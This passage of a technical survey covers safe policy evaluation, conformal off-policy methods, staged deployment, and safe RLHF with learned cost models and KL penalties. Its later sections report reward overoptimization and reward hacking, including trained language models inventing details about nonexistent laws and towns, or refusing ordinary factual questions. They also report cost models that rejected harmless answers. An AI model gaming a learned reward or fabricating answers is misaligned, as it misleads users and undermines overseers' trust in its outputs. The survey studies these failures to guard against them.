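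Switching policies also requires a different kind of weight. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) points out that for a single decision, a new policy changes how likely each outcome is in given circumstances, but not the circumstances themselves. The weight must therefore compare an outcome's probability under the two policies, which engineers usually have to estimate. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) extends the method to whole trajectories, where the weights come from the same products of action probabilities that make long runs hard to evaluate.

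*Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022) selects a subset of records instead. For each record, the method draws an imaginary action and keeps the record if the logged action matches. It draws from an adjusted policy, so that the kept records have the target policy's mix of actions in each situation. Suppose drivers go fast 30% of the time and the target policy does so 50% of the time. If the method drew from the target policy itself, the kept records would still be 30% fast. The method also uses weights to correct the mix of situations. Neither step helps with actions that drivers never took, because the log has no records of them.

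### Limiting the departure from a safe policy

These methods evaluate a policy that somebody has already chosen. If engineers evaluate many candidates and choose the boldest one that looks safe, they again favor underestimated risks. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, make the choice part of the calibration. They start with a safe policy π₀, whose average loss is known to be at most α, and an optimized policy π that nobody has tested. They combine the two as

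πₖ(a | x) ∝ min( π(a | x), k π₀(a | x) ),

where x is the situation and k limits how far the new policy may depart from the safe one. The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose that on the open floor, the safe policy goes fast 30% of the time and the optimized policy 95% of the time. The combined policy then goes fast 37.5% of the time with k = 0.1 and 75% of the time with k = 0.5. Once k exceeds about 3.2, the combined policy is identical to the optimized one. In the aisles, the safe policy never goes fast, so the cap is k × 0 = 0 for every k and the combined policy never goes fast. The cap therefore limits the policy to actions the safe policy sometimes takes, but it cannot show that an untried action is safe.

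To choose k, the method starts near the safe policy and raises k in small steps. At each step, it reweights the recorded losses to match πₖ and adds the largest possible loss, B, for the next case, multiplied by that case's share of the weight. It stops before this total exceeds α. Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the resulting policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α) ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen k would change, in relative terms, if one calibration record were different. With α = 0.05, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.0595.

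The guarantee doesn't require a correct cost model, but it does require that the losses are bounded, that the two policies give positive probability to the same actions, and that the mix of situations stays stable. The last condition is a serious restriction for a vehicle whose actions determine where it goes next. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which take too long to compute, so the experiments use approximations. The guarantee limits the average loss over possible calibration sets, whereas Learn-then-Test limits the chance that a particular calibration set leads to a bad choice.

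Prinster and colleagues tested policy control on two kinds of task. In the first, a program chose which records to learn from next in three datasets, and some choices broke an artificial constraint. Violations stayed at the target level of α = 0.2. The controlled program sometimes also predicted better than the uncontrolled one, perhaps because it avoided uninformative records.

In the second task, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial version of protein design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. The method limited this share, and moderate limits above 0.6 slightly improved the best designs, probably because fewer trials were wasted. But an infeasible design only wastes a trial, and a limit of 0.6 would be far too loose for collisions.

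### Limiting harm to individuals

An average can also hide harm to particular people. If a treatment helps 60% of patients and harms the other 40% equally badly, it improves the average outcome. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, instead limit the harm rate, which is the probability that the policy treats a person who would have done better without treatment:

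P( the policy treats the person, Y(1) = 0 and Y(0) = 1 ) ≤ α.

Y(1) is the person's outcome with treatment and Y(0) the outcome without it, where 1 is good and 0 is bad. Nobody can observe both, so the log never shows for certain whether a treatment did harm. Jin and Egami use a cautious substitute that counts a treated person as possibly harmed if the outcome was bad, and an untreated person as possibly harmed by treatment if the outcome was good.

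For each new person, the method calculates a p-value:

p = (1 + number of possibly harmed people in the calibration data who looked at least as suitable for treatment) / (1 + number of people in the calibration data).

The policy treats a new person only if p ≤ α. With 999 people in the calibration data and α = 0.025, it treats the new person if at most 24 possibly harmed people in that data looked at least as suitable. Any model can rank suitability, and a poor one makes the policy less useful but doesn't raise the harm rate above α.

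Counting every possible harm would make the method too cautious, so it calibrates with whichever group, treated or untreated, gives the tighter limit on harm. If 90% of similar people do well with treatment and 40% do well without it, treatment harms at most 10% based on the treated group's outcomes, and at most 40% based on the untreated group's. The method therefore calibrates with treated people.

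The guarantee requires new people to come from the same population as the data. For a randomized experiment with known treatment probabilities, it then holds at any sample size. For ordinary records, it holds only approximately in large samples, and it also requires no unmeasured confounders, overlap, and a correct model of either treatment assignment or outcomes.

In simulated experiments with 500 to 2,000 records and α = 0.1, the method kept the harm rate at or below 10%, while three other methods far exceeded 10%. With simulated observational records, the method moderately exceeded its limit when both models were wrong.

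Jin and Egami also applied the method to an experiment on conspiracy beliefs. Participants named a conspiracy theory they believed, then talked to a chatbot that either argued against the theory or discussed something neutral. A good outcome was a belief score below 50 afterwards. The limit on the harm rate was 2.5%.

| Policy for the 667 test participants | People treated | Estimated harm rate | Good outcomes |
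|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |
| Maximize good outcomes within the limit | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
| Treat as many as possible within the limit | 615 | 2.1% | 25.0% |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |

The harm estimates are deliberately high but imprecise. The 2.5% estimate has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, so the test data alone can't confirm that the rate is below the limit. The limit also applies to the harm rate across the whole population, not among the people treated, so a policy that treats 5% of people and harms half of them has a harm rate of 2.5%.

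This certificate uses measured outcomes instead of a cost model, but it covers only a single choice between two options that people have already tried.

### Testing the policy itself

The most direct certificate comes from running the finished policy. The calculation that gave the figure of 59 clean fast decisions in an aisle also works for whole episodes. After n independent episodes without a violation, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is close to 0.05 when n is large. Showing that the rate is below 0.001 therefore takes about 3,000 clean episodes. If one episode has a violation, the total required rises to about 4,700.

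A safe policy can easily fail this test. If the true rate is 0.0005, half the permitted rate, the chance of 3,000 clean episodes is only 22%. To have a 90% chance of passing, the policy needs a true rate of about 0.000035. If each episode is an hour of warehouse driving and the vehicle works ten hours a day, the test takes 300 days. Ten vehicles would finish in a month, but their episodes aren't independent if they encounter the same unusual event on the same day.

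After retraining the policy, engineers have to start counting test episodes again from zero. Testing many versions also makes it more likely that one passes by chance. If 50 versions each have a violation rate right at the limit, each has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is 92%. Engineers should therefore choose a version first and then test it on fresh episodes.

Haroon and Fleming ran such tests on their own policies in simulation, training five policies per task and running each for 2,000 new episodes. The average cost across the five policies was within budget on twelve of the fifteen tasks, but the upper limit on each policy's own average cost was within budget on only ten of them. On one of the other two, PointCircle1, three policies had average costs between 4.7 and 7.3, while the remaining two had 27.6 and 59.1 against a budget of 25, a result that was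 hard to predict from the training data.

Many episodes can also go over budget even when the average is within it. From 100 episodes per policy, Haroon and Fleming calculated an upper limit of 22% on the share of episodes over budget across all tasks. For policies that imitated the whole log, the upper limit was 63%.

### Buying overlap in small steps

An operator can also spread direct tests over a gradual deployment. At each stage, the vehicle takes the unfamiliar action rarely enough that even the worst cost not yet ruled out would stay within the budget. The results then allow the vehicle to take the action more often at the next stage. The operator gains overlap by accepting a small, limited risk.

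Suppose the budget is 0.001 collisions per decision, all other driving is free of collisions, and the vehicle makes 10,000 decisions a week. Engineers choose at random which aisle decisions will be fast, so that the trials don't all take place in easy conditions. They stop at the first collision. If there is none, the stages look like this:

| Week | Upper limit on the collision rate of fast aisle driving | Permitted share of all decisions | Fast aisle decisions that week |
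|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.39% | 38 |
| 3 | 0.061 | 1.7% | 165 |
| 4 | 0.014 | 7.2% | 715 |
| 5 | 0.0032 | 20% (all aisle decisions) | 2,000 |

Each upper limit has 95% confidence. Checking it every week doesn't increase the total error because, as with the list of thresholds, a later mistake can happen only if the first wrong limit has already passed.

If the true collision rate of fast aisle driving is 0.01, full deployment in the first week would cause about 20 collisions. The staged plan stops after one collision, most likely in week 2 or 3. The calculation assumes the rate stays the same as fast driving becomes more common. The rate may change, because two fast vehicles can meet in an aisle only when fast driving is frequent enough.

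Prinster and colleagues' method can work in stages too, since each round's outcomes become calibration data for the next. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen, 2026) starts with treatments known to be safe and gradually widens the permitted set. A new treatment must not do worse than standard care by more than a chosen margin. Nobody observes how the same patient would have done under standard care, so the method uses a conformal upper limit for that outcome. If the calibration data came from a different policy, the method reweights them, which again requires overlap.

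This method limits the share of violations during the trials and becomes more cautious when there are too many. In Avery and colleagues' example of a blood pressure drug, the permitted share is 1%, so ten patients in a trial of 1,000 could do worse than the margin allows. The experiments used a simulator of chemical reactions and a set of movie ratings, not patients.

The main objection to staged deployment is that its early stages put people at risk. A 1% violation rate may be acceptable for a temporary rise in blood pressure but not for a death. A supervisor with an external brake can make the trials safer, but engineers must then count every intervention as a violation, or they will underestimate the policy's violation rate. Where even one instance of harm would be unacceptable, they can test with dummies or a simulator. The certificate then applies to those tests, and extending it to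 real pedestrians requires a further assumption about how closely the tests match real encounters.

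## Does the problem arise when language models are trained against a learned cost?

The problem arises with language models too, but in a different form. A language model can write as many new answers as its trainers want without harming anyone. But people have judged only a small fraction of those answers, and a cost model has to predict how they would judge the rest.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on a reward learned from people's comparisons of its answers. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) added a separate safety cost. Annotators marked an answer as harmful if it posed a risk in any of 14 categories. They also ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. A refusal can therefore rank as both less helpful and less harmful than another answer.

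The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. The harm data train a cost model C(x, y), which minimizes

−log σ( C(x, y⁺) − C(x, y⁻) ) − log σ( s⁺ C(x, y⁺) ) − log σ( s⁻ C(x, y⁻) ).

Here y⁺ is the more harmful answer of a pair, and s⁺ and s⁻ are the labels of the two answers, +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless. The comparison term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The label terms push the scores of harmful answers above 0 and those of harmless answers below 0, so 0 is the boundary between them.

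Training then maximizes the average reward, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the average cost score under a limit. As with other constraints on an average, low scores can offset high ones. Dai and colleagues still found that the share of answers people judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% after three rounds of training.

### The missing labels

In the terms used so far, a prompt is a state, a complete answer is an action, and the labeled answers are the log. The model that wrote those answers is the behavior policy, and the model being trained is the target policy.

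State drift matters less here than in the warehouse. If each exchange is a single question and answer, a new policy doesn't change how often each prompt occurs, because users choose the prompts. Safe RLHF covers only this case. In a longer conversation, the model's answers affect what the user writes next, so state drift occurs again.

The actions differ more. Developers can generate any number of new answers from the model, but they have no safety labels for those answers unless they pay people to check them. Dai and colleagues collected new labels on the current model's answers in every round. From the second round on, researchers also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

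The cost model classified 95.6% of test answers correctly in the first round, but only 84.5% and 85.9% in the next two, probably because the new prompts and answers were harder to judge. If Dai and colleagues had stopped labeling after the first round, they would not have seen this lower accuracy.

### What a divergence penalty ensures

RLHF usually subtracts a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the starting model π₀. This divergence is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the trained model's answers. For a fixed multiplier λ, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, give the best policy as

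π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp( [R(x, y) − λ C(x, y)] / β ).

An answer that the starting model could never give still has a probability of zero after training. This rules out almost nothing, because a language model normally gives every sequence of words some probability, however tiny. An answer that the starting model could give may also be unlike any that people have labeled.

A limit on KL still restricts how common a rare kind of answer can become, but not by much. If the starting model gives some kind of answer once in 1,000 times, a KL of 0.37 is enough to raise that to 10%, and a KL of 6.9 is enough to raise it to 100%. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) followed training up to a KL of 64. A KL that large would allow all of a model's answers to come from a set that had a total probability of about 10⁻²⁸ under the starting model.

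*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows the danger with three possible answers. Their starting probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A flaw in the learned reward gives the rare, worst answer the highest score. If the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, the formula above, without a cost, gives these results:

| Penalty weight β | KL | Share of the worst answer | Average true quality |
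|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 9% | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.81 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 3.05 | 86% | 0.47 |

The average learned score rises with each row. With a strong penalty, true quality rises too, because the model mostly moves from the middling answer to the good one, but with a weak penalty the flaw in the learned score has the larger effect. A harmful answer whose learned cost is too low would become more common in the same way.

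*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL penalty can fail completely if the errors in a reward have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size grows. The same applies to costs. Suppose that one answer in a million has a cost score of −1,000 by mistake. Raising the share of such answers to 1% takes a KL of only 0.08 and lowers the average cost by 10, so the other 99% can be far more harmful without the average exceeding its limit. With normally distributed errors, a one-in-a-million error is only about five standard deviations, so the same shift would lower the average by about 0.05 standard deviations. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared to have light tails.

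No single KL value is safe for every model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested training without a KL penalty and found that models with similar KL values overoptimized severely at one size but not at two others. Well-tuned training with the penalty stayed stable. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) explains that KL doesn't depend on where the learned score is wrong. In its calculations, errors among the highest-scoring answers made performance collapse as KL grew, but a score that ranked only the top 10% correctly still led to nearly optimal results.

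### Higher scores without better answers

Overoptimization occurs when training keeps raising a learned score but true quality stops improving or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which true quality, as measured by a fixed "gold" reward model, rose in proportion to the square root of KL divergence and then declined.

Wang and colleagues used two gold models in a similar way. They trained smaller reward models on the gold models' preferences, then trained language models against those reward models with a KL penalty. Of the final gain in learned score, 41% to 66% had no matching gain in gold score. The gold score stopped improving but did not collapse. In one run, the unmatched share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600.

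Two of the smaller reward models led to opposite faults, and their accuracy on held-out comparisons, 79.8% for both, did not reveal either one. Language models trained against the first invented details about nonexistent laws, towns and companies in 97% to 100% of test questions, up from 83% and 95% before training. Those trained against the second left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%.

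Quality can also fall early in training. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), accuracy on a legal reasoning task dropped from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, while the reward used in training rose and KL reached only 0.007. That KL is probably an average per token (word fragment), because a KL of 0.007 over whole answers could move accuracy at most 6 percentage points from the starting model's. Engineers who set a KL limit therefore need to know whether their software reports KL per token or per whole answer.

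### Pessimistic scores and fresh labels

One remedy is to train several score models and combine their outputs cautiously. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several common rules are limits or approximations of one formula. For a cost, it becomes

C̃ = β log( average of exp(Cᵢ/β) over the models i ).

If three models give cost scores of 0, 0 and 3, a very large β gives their mean, 1. With β = 1 the result is 2.0, and the result approaches the maximum, 3, as β approaches zero.

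No such rule can reveal an error that all the models share, and neither can disagreement between cost critics. This may explain why a cautious ensemble failed in experiments by Wang and colleagues. They rewarded each answer with the lower of two models' scores, but neither model could check facts. Judges from a separate model family preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% when training used a single score and no remedy.

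Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had more success by penalizing unfamiliar answers. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, so the method subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward. They tested it on best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the highest-scoring one is selected. The table shows the percentage of selected answers that were correct when N was 512.

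| Test | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BBH-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

With the reward alone, accuracy on GSM8K had peaked at 79.3% at a smaller N. The small network learned only from GSM8K answers, yet on the other two tests it worked best without the reward model. However, a typical answer can still be harmful. More than half of the starting model's answers in *Safe RLHF* were harmful, and a penalty on unfamiliar answers would do nothing about them.

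More labels also reduced the problem: when Wang and colleagues used best-of-64 selection, the unmatched share of the gain fell from 42% with 5,000 labeled pairs to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. They also checked random answers during training, replacing the learned score with the gold score and penalizing answers whose learned score was much too high. Judges preferred the trained model 71.4% of the time with checks on 20% of answers, but only 67.2% with checks on 2% and penalties ten times as large. Retraining the score model on new feedback slows overoptimization too, though *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the benefit shrinks with each round.

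### A high-confidence test of the learned score

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a statistical test to Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains with a stricter constraint, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. The finished model then answers prompts held back from training, 4,000 of them in the main experiments. The cost model scores the answers, and HC-RLHF calculates an upper confidence limit on the average:

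upper limit = mean + t × (standard deviation) / √4000.

The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 for 90% confidence. If the scores have a standard deviation of 10, the margin is 0.2. HC-RLHF returns the model only if the upper limit is within the permitted cost τ. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution.

The finished model writes the test answers itself, so they don't need to overlap with older answers. By the theorem, HC-RLHF returns an unsafe model with probability at most δ, which was 0.1 in the experiments. The theorem assumes that the average score is normally distributed, which is reasonable for 4,000 answers, and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

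But the guarantee concerns harm as the cost model scores it, not actual harm. The paper defines a model as unsafe if E[C(x, y)] − τ is above zero, where C is the learned cost model. If C gives a dangerous kind of answer a low score, such answers will pass whether 4,000 or 4 million of them are tested.

The limit is also hard to interpret. HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, without the label terms that Dai and colleagues used. Adding 5 to every score would leave the training loss unchanged, so a score of 0 does not necessarily mark the boundary between safe and harmful. In later work with a cost model trained the same way, the starting model's average score was about 0, although the cost model rated only 55% of the starting model's answers as safe. If the starting average was also about 0 in HC-RLHF, a limit of τ = 0 required little improvement.

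In 30 trials with τ = 0, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. The 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is therefore 9.5%, just within the permitted 10%. In one trial at each of five limits from 0 to −12, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF failed the two strictest. In all these trials, failures were judged using the cost model.

A GPT-4-class model provided outside evidence by comparing answers to 100 prompts. For a Llama model, it rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29, with 25 ties. This suggests a real improvement but doesn't show how often either method produces harmful answers.

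With human labels on the 4,000 test answers, the test would bound the rate of harm as people judge it. If people found 98 harmful answers (2.45%), the 95% upper limit on that rate would be about 2.9%.

### Where people disagree with the cost model

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) compared cost models' outputs with people's judgments. They argue that comparisons between answers can outweigh safety labels, since five answers to a prompt have five labels but form ten pairs. A safe answer can then get a positive cost score just because another answer was safer. They instead trained a cost model on 2,500 examples labeled safe or unsafe, and trained a language model against it.

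Each language model answered 1,000 prompts, and both cost models judged all the answers. People then checked the answers that passed.

| Language model | Cost model | Passed as safe | Of these, unsafe according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Its own | 898 | 56 |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF's | 230 | 13 |
| Safe RLHF | Certifiable Safe RLHF's | 786 | 72 |
| Safe RLHF | Its own | 94 | 8 |

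The older cost model rejected at least 625 answers from Certifiable Safe RLHF that people considered safe. Pandit and colleagues attribute such errors partly to alarming words. For example, the model gave a high cost to a harmless answer that advised calling a locksmith.

The new cost model passes far more safe answers, but it misses much of the remaining harm. Among answers from the model trained against it, it rejected 102 and passed 56 that were unsafe. Even if all 102 rejected answers were unsafe, it missed 56 of 158 unsafe answers, so its miss rate was at least 35%. For Safe RLHF's answers, the same calculation gives at least 25%. Training against a cost model tends to remove the harm that the cost model can detect, so the remaining harm is likely to be the kind it misses.

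"Certifiable" refers to a theorem about the optimizer. If the penalty weight is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward, the average learned cost exceeds its limit by at most ε. Like HC-RLHF's guarantee, this applies to the learned score.

### A separate judge and unfamiliar prompts

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole distribution of cost scores instead of only the average. A model's costs are stochastically smaller than the starting model's if they are lower at every percentile. The paper's method, RAD, measures how far each percentile has improved, adds up the improvements and requires the total to reach a set amount. It can give extra weight to the most harmful answers so that good average behavior doesn't hide them.

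RAD was tested on HarmBench, a collection of prompts written to provoke harmful answers and not used in training. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, judged which of two answers was less harmful. The table compares some versions of RAD with Safe RLHF. On familiar prompts, RAD's cost model rated 93% of Safe RLHF's answers as safe.

| Weight on percentiles | Rated safe by the cost model, familiar prompts | HarmBench: win / tie / lose |
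|---|---|---|
| Rising exponentially | 96% | 28.0% / 52.2% / 19.9% |
| Rising as a power | 96% | 30.4% / 48.9% / 20.7% |
| Wang distortion (mostly the highest costs) | 96% | 24.7% / 49.7% / 25.5% |
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% / 22.2% / 39.8% |
| A single percentile | 88% | 39.6% / 28.6% / 31.8% |

Most versions that emphasized high costs did somewhat better than Safe RLHF, while equal weighting did about as well. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. The cost model's ratings did not predict the HarmBench results well. The single-percentile version had the lowest rating but won more often than it lost, whereas the Wang version had one of the highest ratings but won about as often as it lost. The prompts and the judge both changed between the two tests, so either could explain the mismatch.

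GPT-4o-mini can make mistakes too, but training did not optimize against its verdicts, so the models could not learn to exploit its errors. Pairwise results still don't give a harm rate, because two models that both help with a dangerous request would count as a tie.

### Which overlap checks work for text

Almost every long answer is unique, so counting how often one appears in the log is useless. The earlier rule requiring 59 clean records can apply only to kinds of answers, such as medical advice about drug doses, and someone has to define those kinds.

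Density ratios are easier to calculate for language models than in hospitals, because engineers can compute the probability of any answer a model might write. If they still have the model that wrote the labeled answers, they don't have to estimate the behavior policy. But the ratio for an answer is a product over its tokens, so its variance can grow quickly with length, like that of the weight of a long run. If the squared ratio averages 1.05 per token, independently of earlier tokens, the effective sample size for 200-token answers is about 1/17,000 of the number of labels. Reweighting is therefore practical only for short answers or for a model that has barely changed.

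Distance in a learned representation carries over better to language models. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures how far an answer's features lie from those of the starting model's answers, adjusting for how much each feature normally varies, and subtracts a penalty from the reward that grows with the distance. Yu and colleagues' prediction error serves the same purpose. Both methods use the reward model's own features, which can hide gaps just as other learned representations can. For example, a fabricated answer looks familiar if the features don't distinguish a real law from an invented one.

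Engineers can also compare simple properties of new and labeled answers, such as topic, language, length and how often the model refuses. In one setting that Wang and colleagues tested, the average answer grew from 218 to 847 tokens during training, which would have been obvious from a histogram of lengths. The readable rules described earlier can also use these properties.

The most informative check is to have people label a random sample of the trained model's answers before release and compare the labels with the cost model's predictions. This check has no safe equivalent in the warehouse. The sample should include answers that the cost model rejected, so that engineers can estimate what share of the harm it misses. The check tests the cost model on the answers that optimization has led to, but it takes annotators' time. The annotators also have to recognize the harm, which is difficult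 when it is, for example, a subtle error in medical advice.
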